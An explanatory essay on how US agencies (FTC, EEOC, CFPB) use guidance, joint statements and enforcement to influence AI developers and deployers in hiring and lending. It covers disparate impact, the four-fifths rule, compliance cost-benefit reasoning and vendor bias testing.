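# How enforcement signals from US agencies change what AI developers do

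## The three agencies, their laws and the signals they send

Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence, but companies in the United States that build or use AI must still obey decades-old laws on consumer protection, employment and credit. Three federal agencies make most of the decisions about how to apply those laws to software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination at work, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lenders and other sellers of financial products.

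The three agencies can tell AI companies what they expect without a new law. An agency can publish its interpretation of an existing statute, open an investigation that becomes public, or sue one company with a complaint that others can read. An enforcement signal is any public act like these, by which an agency tells companies how it interprets existing law and whom it may pursue. Whether these signals change the AI that companies build, sell and use depends first on what each agency has the power to do.

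### What each agency can and cannot do

The FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. According to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on the technology involved, so a company that advertises an accuracy its AI tool does not have is making a deceptive claim. Lawyers now call false or unsupported claims about AI "AI washing".

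Section 5 covers nearly every business except banks, federal credit unions and common carriers, but the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone. It can obtain civil penalties if a company breaks an existing order against it or knowingly breaks one of the FTC's trade regulation rules, which are binding rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. It can also obtain them if the FTC has already condemned the same practice in a fully litigated proceeding against someone else and the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful. Some of the narrower statutes that the FTC enforces allow penalties for a first violation, so a company's exposure to penalties depends partly on which law the complaint cites.

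The FTC can write binding rules, but the process is slow. It must have reason to believe a practice is prevalent before it begins, and it must offer hearings where interested parties have limited rights of cross-examination. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction, but since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, it can no longer use that route to get money for consumers. It does not carry out routine inspections.

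The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, along with separate statutes on age, disability and genetic information. These laws apply however an employer makes its decisions, whether through a manager or a résumé filter. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of how lenders test for discrimination, contrasts the EEOC with financial regulators and calls it "almost completely reactive". The EEOC mostly acts after a worker or applicant files a complaint. It investigates, then either sues or issues a notice that lets the individual sue. It cannot fine an employer for discrimination and has to persuade a court to award relief.

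The EEOC (2016) explained in a public bulletin that Congress authorized it to issue binding regulations under the age, disability and genetic information statutes, but only procedural ones under Title VII. Courts therefore follow the EEOC's view of what counts as race or sex discrimination under Title VII only as far as they find it persuasive.

The CFPB has the strongest formal powers of the three agencies. It enforces, among other laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which bars creditors from discriminating against applicants on grounds that include race, sex, age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. ECOA also requires creditors to send an adverse action notice giving their specific reasons when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders that this duty holds even when a complex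 algorithm made the decision. The CFPB also writes Regulation B, the binding rule that implements ECOA. The 2010 statute that created the bureau lets it seek civil penalties for a first violation, on a scale that rises if the company acted recklessly or knowingly.

Unlike the EEOC, the CFPB can examine a lender's practices whether or not anyone suspects a violation, a power called supervision. Supervision covers banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets and a range of other lenders. How strictly the bureau uses this power depends on policy. The Trump administration suspended most of the agency's work in 2025. Examinations restarted in spring 2026, and more than half of those that followed went through a lenient "expedited review", according to people who spoke to Gillison (2026), in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*. State attorneys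 general, bank regulators, the Justice Department and the FTC can also enforce some of the same consumer finance laws, and borrowers can sue under ECOA themselves.

### Disparate impact, with numbers

Much of the argument over AI in hiring and lending depends on the legal distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's alert, gives a pre-software example of disparate impact. A rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds excludes more women than men, and is illegal unless business necessity justifies it.

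For example, an employer's screening software might mark down applicants with long gaps in their work history. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software passes 60 men and 30 women, women pass at half the men's rate, even though the software has no field for sex and nobody meant to exclude women. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so at least 48 women would have to pass to meet the rule. The employer can still defend the criterion by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. The applicants can answer that a criterion with a smaller disparity would have worked as well and that the employer refused to adopt it.

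The disparate-impact doctrine matters for AI because a model can pick up stand-ins for race or sex from past data without anyone intending it, and a disparate treatment claim requires proof of intent. All three agencies have now abandoned the doctrine. The EEOC told its field offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by September 30, 2025, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test", the credit version of the doctrine, from Regulation B, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The Justice Department concluded in June that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The FTC issued its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* in August, arguing that the doctrine pushes businesses to balance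 outcomes by race to avoid liability and that the agency never had authority to apply it.

The statutes did not change. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, as the law firm Ogletree advised employers. The law on credit is less settled. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to cover disparate impact, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now says it does not.

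### Who builds and who uses

An AI developer is the company that builds a system, and a deployer is the company that uses it on customers, applicants or borrowers. Sometimes one firm is both, but banks often buy credit scores and employers often buy screening software, and then the law tends to apply to the buyer. ECOA applies to those who extend credit, and Black and colleagues point out that vendors of credit scores fall outside the fair lending regime. Title VII likewise applies mainly to employers. A signal from the EEOC or the CFPB therefore reaches most developers indirectly, through customers who ask harder questions before they buy. The FTC has the most direct authority over developers, because Section 5 covers companies that sell software in commerce.

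### From a blog post to a binding order

Signals differ in how much work they take the agency to produce. A company may reasonably discount a warning that took an afternoon to write and take seriously one that occupied a legal team for two years. The table lists the signals from least work to most.

| Signal | What the agency spends | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or blog post | A little staff time | Nobody |
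| Guidance document | Drafting and legal review, sometimes a vote and public comment | Nobody outside the agency |
| Joint statement | The same, plus agreement among several agencies | Nobody |
| Information request | Staff to draft the questions and study the answers | The recipients, who must answer |
| Investigation | Months or years of staff work | The target, which must produce documents and testimony |
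| Lawsuit | Lawyers, experts and the risk of losing | Nobody until a court rules, then the defendant |
| Consent order | A finished investigation, a negotiation and years of monitoring | The company that settles |

The agencies acknowledge that the documents in the upper rows are not binding. The EEOC tells the public that its guidance lacks the force of law, the CFPB wrote in its 2023 circular that such documents impose no legal requirements on outsiders, and the FTC wrote in the first footnote of its August 2026 statement that the text binds neither the public nor the FTC. The same is true of the April 2023 joint statement, in which the three agencies and the Justice Department pledged to apply their existing powers to automated systems.

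EEOC documents cannot create legal duties, but some can protect employers that follow them. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Regulations; conformity of regulations with administrative procedure provisions*, an employer that relied in good faith on a written interpretation or opinion of the EEOC has a complete defense under Title VII, even if the EEOC later rescinds the document or a court finds it invalid. This gives employers a concrete reason to read such documents, but not every EEOC document provides the defense. The EEOC's staff also write "technical assistance", which needs only the Chair's approval and is meant to help the public understand positions the EEOC already holds.

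The signals in the middle of the table are the first that compel a company to respond. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires a company to answer written questions for a study, and the FTC can issue one without a particular violation in mind. A company that ignores the order eventually owes a penalty for each day of default. A civil investigative demand, often called a civil subpoena, is part of an investigation and can require documents, testimony and written answers. Neither requires the company to change its product. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, so rival companies tend to hear of one only when the target discloses it or somebody leaks it.

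A lawsuit costs an agency money and can also require a vote of its commissioners. Since January 2026, a majority of the EEOC's commissioners has had to approve nearly every suit the agency files, according to Seyfarth. Most companies would rather settle than fight, and an FTC settlement usually takes the form of a consent order, in which the company accepts stated duties and gives up its right to appeal without admitting liability. Later violations carry civil penalties. The FTC can also relax the duties in an order, as it agreed to do for the car dealers Napleton and Passport alongside its August 2026 statement.

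### Whom a case deters

A case can deter both the company that the agency pursues (specific deterrence) and other companies that hear about it (general deterrence). An agency that brings a handful of AI cases a year relies heavily on general deterrence, since specific deterrence affects only the few firms it pursues.

An FTC consent order binds the company that signed it. It does not expose a competitor to penalties for doing the same thing, because that liability requires a litigated finding, which settlements avoid. A competitor that changes its conduct after reading a consent order therefore does so because it is guessing whom the FTC will pursue next or because it dislikes the publicity. Specific deterrence, the order's effect on the company that signed it, is easier to observe because the order lists what the company must do and the agency can check.

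### Grading the evidence

Claims that a signal worked often rest on different kinds of evidence, which can be sorted into four grades from weakest to strongest.

Attention is the weakest evidence that a signal has changed what companies do. On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on companies that use personal data to set individual prices. The law firm Paul Weiss explained the proposal to businesses in a client memo, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The memo shows that lawyers noticed the proposal, but not whether any retailer changed a price.

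The next response is paperwork, such as a new policy, a committee or a testing procedure. One lawyer told Black and colleagues about a company policy that rates each lending model by risk and sets the amount of discrimination testing to match. Such a policy goes beyond attention and may well change which models the lender approves, but it may also change nothing. Black and colleagues cite earlier research on discrimination and privacy law in which firms used the latitude in the rules to appear compliant instead of changing their conduct.

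A product change is stronger evidence, because users then get a different system. In the hiring example, the vendor would withdraw the feature that marks applicants down for gaps in their work history. The last grade, outcome, is met if fewer people come to harm, for example if 50 women in a hundred now pass the screen where 30 did before. A product change can fail to improve outcomes, since a model that loses one variable may recover much the same information from others.

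### When the change has another cause

Even a real product change may have nothing to do with the agency. If the vendor drops its gap penalty six months after the EEOC publishes advice on hiring software, the advice could be the reason, but so could a private lawsuit, a new state law, a large customer that threatened to leave, or an engineer who found that the penalty didn't predict job performance. Agencies also tend to write about practices that are already under attack, so one scandal can produce both the signal and the change, and a simple before-and-after comparison will credit the agency with all of it. Companies' own explanations are of limited help, because a firm worried about liability has reason to describe a forced change as a routine upgrade.

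Better evidence compares companies that a signal reached with similar companies that it did not. Black and colleagues make a rough version of this comparison. Everyone they interviewed at an institution subject to fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit, whereas earlier research had found that firms outside that law do not always have such teams. The contrast suggests that the legal regime as a whole matters. However, the study relied on 35 interviews with people who already worked on the problem, whom the researchers found through professional contacts and referrals. It also cannot isolate the effect of guidance, because regulated lenders face the statute, private suits and inspections as well.

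If companies abandon a practice once an agency stops asking for it, the agency's signal was probably sustaining it. It is harder to tell why a company keeps a practice. An employer that still tests its software for disparate impact in late 2026 may be acting out of habit or conviction, or because applicants can still sue under Title VII.

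## How an agency statement reaches a company's decisions

The engineers who build a hiring or lending model rarely read agency documents. They usually learn what an agency has published from lawyers, compliance staff, customers and insurers, each of whom decides how much to pass on. A nonbinding statement can still change a product, but only if several people in turn act on it.

### From the agency's text to the product

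Law firms usually move first, because an alert about new agency text takes little work to write and may bring in clients. These alerts also tend to turn the agency's warning into a list of tasks. On April 25, 2023, the FTC, the EEOC, the CFPB and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems that contained no instructions for companies. Kelley Drye's alert, *FTC, CFPB, DOJ, and EEOC Pledge Increased Focus on Discrimination in AI* (2023), appeared the next day. Two days later, Mayer Brown's *US FTC, DOJ, EEOC, and CFPB Release Joint Statement on AI, Discrimination* (2023) advised companies to set up a governance framework that scrutinizes data inputs, model outputs and documentation. Another law firm, Proskauer, told employers to test and validate their systems regularly.

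An alert helps only the people who receive it. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, described small makers of phone apps who wanted to comply with the law but mostly did not know what it required. He said cases against other companies did not deter them because they never heard about them. Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed Vladeck for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), a study of why companies follow agency documents that have no binding force. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in eight fields of regulation between September 2016 and July 2017, about half of them from industry and a quarter from the agencies. Earlier interview studies of guidance had each covered one field.

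The person who decides how a company responds to an agency statement is often not a lawyer. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 firm told Parrillo that nobody in her department searched systematically for new guidance, because there was too much of it. Product safety and quality staff handled it instead, and they tended to do what the government asked. Compliance officers tended to do the same. Many are not lawyers, and they rarely care whether a requirement comes from a binding rule or a bulletin. A young software company may have no safety, quality or compliance staff, so an agency alert may reach only an outside lawyer, who correctly points out that the text is not binding.

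The next step is the contract with the developer. The law falls mainly on the employer or lender that buys a model, so the buyer's lawyers have a reason to shift some of the risk to the developer. They can ask for bias test results, the right to audit the model, or an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if somebody sues over the tool. Seyfarth suggests that employers talk to their AI vendors about the likelihood of scrutiny. If many customers ask for test results, a developer may decide to fix the model. An indemnity changes only who pays. A small employer that buys a standard product may have to accept the vendor's terms.

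Insurers could add similar pressure by asking about automated screening before they sell cover against discrimination claims. But insurance also weakens that pressure, because a company with good cover loses less when somebody sues and has less reason to fix its screening tool. This link is the hardest to observe because insurers don't usually publish how they weigh such risks.

An agency's legal theory can also reach a company through private plaintiffs, who can sue whether or not the agency does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company that sells hiring software to employers. The EEOC did not bring the case, but according to Seyfarth it filed a brief supporting the applicant's argument that a vendor can be directly liable for discrimination. The judge allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, nobody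 might be liable if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. The EEOC's brief thus helped expose a developer to liability that the agency's own guidance could not create. The litigation continued after the EEOC lost interest in disparate impact. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday would have to answer California claims about its software.

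Someone who runs the product ultimately has to decide whether to change it in response to an agency statement. Removing a feature may reduce sales and retraining a model takes engineers' time, while a written policy costs very little and can satisfy a customer's questionnaire. A company can therefore respond with a new policy and leave the product unchanged.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

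Parrillo's interviewees described the final decision in terms close to a textbook formula. An executive at a drug manufacturer told him that her company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage to the business, and sets the result against the benefits of departing from the guidance. In its basic form, a company takes a precaution when

cost of the precaution < chance that someone pursues the company × loss if someone does.

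Parrillo separates the right-hand side into four parts. Let *d* be the chance that the agency detects the conduct and opens a case, *C* the cost of the case whatever its outcome, *v* the chance that the case ends in a finding of a violation, and *S* the cost of the sanction. The expected loss is *d* × (*C* + *v* × *S*), and the part in brackets is the "loss if someone does" in the simple version.

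Separating *S* from *C* shows why an agency with weak penalties can still matter. In an FTC case, *S* often includes no fine, but *C* still includes legal bills, managers' time and bad publicity, which interviewees mentioned most often. The share price studies that Parrillo reviews suggest that the cost of bad publicity depends on who was harmed. When a company has harmed its own customers or investors, its shares often lose much more value than it later pays in penalties and damages, seven times as much in one study of accounting fraud. When the victims are outsiders, the loss roughly matches those payments. By that logic, publicity should cost more to a company that lied to buyers about its AI product than to a vendor whose software rejected people who weren't its customers. Discrimination may be an exception, since one interviewee thought that a public accusation of racial bias would make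 financial institutions change their practices.

Suppose a hypothetical employer uses screening software. A discrimination case would cost it $2 million a year, and a bias audit would cost $50,000 a year. The audit's cost consists of $30,000 for upkeep and $20,000 for the yearly share of setup, which includes cleaning the data, choosing an auditor and training staff.

| Invented situation | Chance of a case | Expected loss | Start an audit for $50,000? | Keep an existing audit for $30,000? |
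|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1% | $20,000 | No | No |
| Guidance in force | 4% | $80,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance withdrawn, private suits continue | 2% | $40,000 | No | Yes |

The chance stays above its starting point in the last row because plaintiffs' lawyers have learned the argument by then. Starting an audit makes sense only if the chance is above 2.5% ($50,000 divided by $2 million), but continuing one makes sense down to 1.5%. If the chance stays between those two figures after a short-lived signal ends, employers that started audits while it was in force may continue them, while otherwise identical newcomers skip them.

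The example overstates the audit's value because it assumes that an audited company faces no risk. If the audit only halves the chance of a case, from 4% to 2%, it saves $40,000 a year. That is less than its $50,000 cost, so the audit is not worth starting even with the guidance in force. An audit can also add to the loss if it finds a disparity that the company ignores, since a plaintiff may be able to obtain the report.

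Managers also act on their own estimate of the chance of enforcement, which may be wrong. A law firm's alert can quickly raise that estimate without any change in the agency's budget, and a year without cases can lower it again. Apart from a randomized experiment on managers, most of the evidence on how they form these estimates comes from interviews. The formula also treats the company as one person, but a case can hurt particular employees even though the company pays the penalty. Parrillo reports that banks sometimes abandon a product as soon as an enforcement action starts, which damages the careers of the people who developed it, and that bank staff therefore hesitate to develop new products without some assurance from the regulator.

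### Why some agencies' guidance counts for more

Parrillo found four reasons companies follow agency guidance, and the threat of a single case is only one of them. Some companies need the agency's permission to sell a product or complete a merger, and they don't want to argue with the official who grants it. Others deal with the same agency for years and want to stay on good terms with it. Companies may also have compliance staff, who often treat guidance as if it were law. Parrillo found that guidance has little influence where these conditions are weak or absent, as they are in much of the AI industry.

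Of the three agencies, the CFPB has the most influence, at least over large banks. Those banks expect examiners, and trouble with the bureau can delay a merger. The CFPB has less influence over companies that lend or collect debts without a bank charter. An interviewee who had held senior posts at the bureau said that banks generally read guidance and act on it, but that other firms are often "willing to take their chances" and hope the agency never finds them. Some of these firms never see an examiner. A former CFPB official said their compliance depends on their own culture or on whether they have private equity investors, who may insist on it.

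The same former official said that regulated firms cared what the CFPB thought but cared little what the FTC thought. Vladeck's explanation, from the FTC's side, was that reputable companies already follow industry norms and the agency tends to win cases only against firms that fall below them, so guidance cannot by itself set a higher standard. Dishonest companies ignore guidance because they are unlikely to be caught. The FTC brought about 25 cases against debt-settlement firms, each of which required its own proof, and many other scams carried on. The agency could sue quickly enough to force the scammers out only after it had finished a binding rule. Vladeck gave one example of guidance that changed the conduct of reputable firms, the FTC's 2009 advice on paid endorsements in social media, but he thought it had worked because it restored an existing norm that the new medium had disrupted.

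Vladeck's distinction is still useful for AI products, though they differ in many ways from debt-settlement scams. An agency that warns developers against inventing accuracy figures for an AI tool is restating an old norm about honest advertising. But many developers had never tested for bias before release, and on Vladeck's account an agency could rarely get them to do so through guidance alone.

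The EEOC was not among the eight fields Parrillo studied. The closest parallel in his study is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. OSHA grants no approvals, has no continuing relationship with most employers, and has so few inspectors that interviewees estimated an average of 70 to 140 years between visits. A former OSHA official said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all", though large firms with safety departments paid more attention. The EEOC also grants no approvals and mostly waits for complaints, so the parallel suggests that its advice on software would influence large employers and few others. This inference from a different agency may understate the EEOC's influence, because private plaintiffs can cite its documents.

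Parrillo found interviewees by asking knowledgeable people to recommend others. This method suits a subject that nobody had studied systematically, but it cannot show how many companies follow guidance. His interviews also ended years before the agencies published most of their documents on AI.

### The joint statement of April 2023

*Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (2023) shows clearly how an agency statement reaches a company's decisions because it created no new legal obligations. In its three pages, the heads of the CFPB (Rohit Chopra), the Civil Rights Division (Kristen Clarke), the EEOC (Charlotte Burrows) and the FTC (Lina Khan) pledged to monitor how companies develop and use automated systems. They also pledged to use their existing powers "vigorously", whether a violation involved traditional methods or advanced technology.

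The four officials named three sources of discrimination. The data may be unrepresentative or carry past bias, the model may be too opaque to judge for fairness, and the developer may have misunderstood the setting in which customers would use it. Most of the remaining text lists what each agency had already done. The officials wrote in a closing note that the document is not final agency action. Courts generally review only final action, so a company that disliked the statement had nothing to challenge in court.

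The agencies added a joint threat. Khan said in the CFPB's press release (2023), "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The same release invited engineers and data scientists to report discrimination by the companies they worked for. In the model's terms, this invitation was probably the most concrete step of the day, because tips from insiders raise the chance of detection, and bias inside an AI system is hard to see from outside.

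The law firms Mayer Brown and Proskauer recognized that the statement did not change the law, and the trade newspaper American Banker noted that the agencies had issued no new guidance. Manatt's *AI Has Captured the Attention of the U.S. Public—and Federal Enforcers* conceded that the contents might not be novel, but urged companies to act on the statement's compliance hints because the leaders of such different agencies rarely presented a united front. Mayer Brown told clients that the statement helped clarify the agencies' priorities and could help companies "proactively justify AI compliance" while the law was still developing. An employee who already wanted a bias audit could therefore cite the statement to the person who controlled the budget.

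A year later, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), dated April 4, added the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor to the pledge, bringing the total to nine agencies. It carried the same disclaimer. The list of completed work had grown to include a second CFPB circular on explaining credit refusals, a second EEOC document on hiring software, and an FTC order that banned a company from using facial recognition for surveillance. The Labor Department had also begun to require documents about AI and automated hiring systems when it reviewed federal contractors. That requirement applied directly to companies, but it was based on the department's existing power to inspect contractors, not on the pledge. The Justice Department now labels its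 announcement of the wider pledge as archived content.

Much less enforcement followed than the word "vigorously" implied, at least on employment. The EEOC's best-known case on hiring software, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled after the statement, in August 2023, but the EEOC had filed it in 2022. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants allegedly rejected because of their age. Seyfarth adds that the software simply asked for a date of birth and rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which doesn't require AI. By Seyfarth's account, the EEOC never sued an employer over its use of AI, and its main contribution was the brief in the Workday case. The FTC did bring cases, but it had already been ordering companies to destroy algorithms built on improperly collected data before the pledge.

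The evidence of the statement's effect therefore shows only attention, the weakest grade. Lawyers read the statement and advised clients about it, but their alerts do not show how many clients took the advice. Even the attention had several causes. In the same alert, Mayer Brown also pointed to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a federal request for comments on AI accountability, and new privacy laws in several states. A company that began testing its models in mid-2023 could have been responding to any of these or to the statement.

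### The complaint about fair notice

Companies that receive these signals often object that agencies are making law without following the required procedure. This objection has two versions, with conflicting implications.

The first criticism is of "regulation by enforcement", in which an agency that has published no clear standard sues one company over a practice, and other companies have to work out the rule from the complaint and the settlement. The company it sued learns the rule only after breaking it. A vague statutory word such as "unfair" makes the problem worse, and when a case settles, no judge decides whether the agency's reading is correct.

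The second version targets guidance itself. Before an agency can issue a binding rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, but it can skip these steps if it calls the text guidance. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, argues that agencies use guidance to bind the public without adequate notice or input. The law professor Robert Anthony made the influential academic case in 1992, arguing that agencies often intended to bind companies through documents they described as non-binding.

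Parrillo's interviews partly support Anthony's charge. He found that companies often have no practical choice but to follow guidance, and that officials are sometimes unwilling to consider other approaches, but he found little bad faith. The pressure comes mainly from what Congress put in the statutes, such as approval requirements and heavy sanctions, which officials who write guidance cannot remove. Industry often adds to the rigidity, because companies call it unfair when a competitor gets an exception. An agency could allow exceptions, explain each one and extend it to every similar case, but many agencies don't have the staff time.

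Guidance gives companies notice, which is the most direct reply to the complaint about enforcement without guidance. Many companies ask for it. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration said that drug makers care less about flexibility than about certainty, and described their attitude as "tell me what to do, and I'll do it". Someone who objects both to cases without guidance and to guidance without public comment is in effect asking for a formal rule on every question. For the FTC, that would mean years of hearings on each practice, during which the technology would change.

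In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a hotel company argued that the FTC had never told it what data security the law required. The appeals court ruled that the company was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant but not of the FTC's interpretation, because the court would interpret the statute itself. The court also noted that the FTC had already published a guidebook and complaints against other companies with similar failings. Limits on FTC fines and the good-faith defense for employers under Title VII further reduce the problem of unclear notice.

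These replies work better for some signals than for others. When the CFPB insists that lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit, it relies on a duty lenders have had for decades, and it is hard to see how an algorithm could have made that duty a surprise. The replies are weaker for the joint statement. In it, four agencies warned that biased data and opaque models could break the law, but they set no figure for an acceptable disparity and described no test that would satisfy them. A developer who read the statement in April 2023 knew the agencies were watching but could not tell when it had done enough.

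## Hiring software and EEOC advice without inspections

In 1978 the EEOC published a figure for an acceptable disparity in hiring, whereas the 2023 joint statement gave developers none. The figure, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC adopted to help employers judge whether their tests were lawful under Title VII. Decades later, some developers of hiring software built the rule into their products, which makes the Guidelines the best candidate for an old guidance document that shaped AI. The EEOC doesn't carry out routine inspections, so its advice has to influence developers through complaints, lawsuits and the wish of buyers and sellers for a standard they can cite.

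### The documents of 2022 and 2023

On May 12, 2022, the EEOC published its first document on hiring software, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022). It described three common ways an employer's tool can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The employer may fail to provide a "reasonable accommodation", such as letting an applicant answer aloud instead of typing. The tool may "screen out" a person whose disability lowers their score but who could do the job, with an accommodation if necessary. Or the tool may ask about health or disability before the employer makes a conditional job offer.

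Many of the EEOC's examples concern product design. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in their work history may reject someone who stopped working to have medical treatment. Video software that scores speech patterns is unlikely to be fair to an applicant with a speech impediment. A blind applicant can't play a memory game on a screen but may have an excellent memory. Even if the developer has good evidence that the game measures memory accurately for most people, an employer could still break the law by rejecting this applicant. The EEOC advised employers to choose tools that directly measure the abilities a job requires, to tell applicants what a tool measures, and to ask vendors whether any measured traits correlate with particular disabilities.

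The second document, *Select Issues* (2023), came out on May 18, 2023, and dealt with disparate impact under Title VII. In both documents the EEOC told employers that they may be responsible for a tool that a vendor designed or runs. In one example from the 2022 document, an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition makes the test difficult, and the vendor does nothing. The employer is probably responsible even if it never heard about the request. In 2023 the EEOC added that an employer could be liable even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool produced no disparity. An employer that took this advice seriously would want to see the vendor's figures.

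Developers often produce several versions of a model that work about equally well. In its 2023 document, the EEOC warned that failing to adopt a less discriminatory version that was under consideration could create liability. A careful developer would therefore compare versions for disparity before choosing one, but a lawyer worried about liability might advise against the comparison because it leaves a record.

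Law firms published alerts within a day of each EEOC document. Klehr's *EEOC and DOJ Warn That Artificial Intelligence and Other Hiring Tools* (2022) appeared on May 13, 2022, and Seyfarth's *EEOC Issues Technical Assistance Guidance On The Use Of Advanced Technology Tools* (2023) on May 19, 2023. Seyfarth told clients that the EEOC had announced no new policy, as the EEOC had written in the document. These alerts show only that law firms were paying attention. The EEOC took both of its documents down in 2025.

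### The four-fifths rule in figures

The EEOC's 2023 document gives the example of a personality test, scored by an algorithm, that 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, and their ratio of 0.5 is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The rule takes no account of how many people applied. Courts often prefer to ask whether chance could explain the gap. One common test divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

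z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall selection rate. By convention, a result above about 2 is statistically significant. The table applies both tests to the EEOC's example and to two invented employers.

| Case | Selected, higher group | Selected, lower group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
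|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC example | 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.50 | Fails | 3.1 |
| Small employer | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | 0.9 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Passes | 11.4 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule over a difference of two people, which could easily be chance. The large employer passes, although 800 fewer people in one group advance, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. The EEOC warned in 2023 that smaller differences can indicate adverse impact where an employer makes many selections, and that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a procedure is lawful. It suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a standard such as statistical significance.

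Software that gives applicants a label instead of a pass or fail is also hard to test before it is sold. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a Workday feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply. In one group 30 get "strong" and 30 get "good", and in the other 20 get "strong" and 34 get "good". If an employer interviews only the "strong" candidates, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but if it also interviews the "good" ones, the ratio is 0.9, which passes. The developer does not know which cutoff each customer will use, so it cannot determine before the sale whether the customer's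 results will pass.

### How the rule got into vendors' tests

In 2022 the EEOC explained that when vendors call a tool "bias-free", they typically mean they have taken steps to prevent disparate impact by race, sex and the other traits in Title VII. Some test the tool on people from different demographic groups, compare the average results, and modify it if one group does worse.

Research from before the EEOC's AI documents ties this practice to the four-fifths rule. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) studied the public statements of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments. Many disclosed little, but those that made concrete claims about bias focused on equal selection rates and compliance with the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) audited one vendor, pymetrics, which assessed applicants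 through games. The audit, which had access to the company's code, confirmed that pymetrics checked its models against the rule before customers used them. Because pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its staff were co-authors, this is weaker evidence than an independent inspection, though stronger than marketing material.

A vendor that rejects or retrains a model because its selection-rate ratio is below 0.8 has changed its product. This is the strongest evidence of an effect in hiring, but vendors might also test for bias simply because their customers fear being sued. Employers have faced disparate-impact claims under Title VII for more than fifty years. The statute does not contain the number 0.8, though, and only the 1978 guidelines readily explain why vendors chose that threshold.

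Vendors' testing also has the same gaps as the guidelines. The Uniform Guidelines do not apply to disability discrimination, and the EEOC wrote that disability requires something different from the usual bias tests. But vendors might have left disability out of their tests even if the guidelines had covered it. A vendor that tries a tool on a customer's employees generally can't know which of them have a disability, and a group average reveals little about a condition that affects each person differently.

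The rule may also have made some tests weaker. Without it, a vendor might have adopted the significance tests that courts often use, which are much harder to pass for a platform with thousands of applicants. The guidelines probably determined which measure vendors chose, which is evidence that products changed. It doesn't show that more applicants from disadvantaged groups got interviews, because a vendor's test sample may not resemble the people who later apply to a particular customer.

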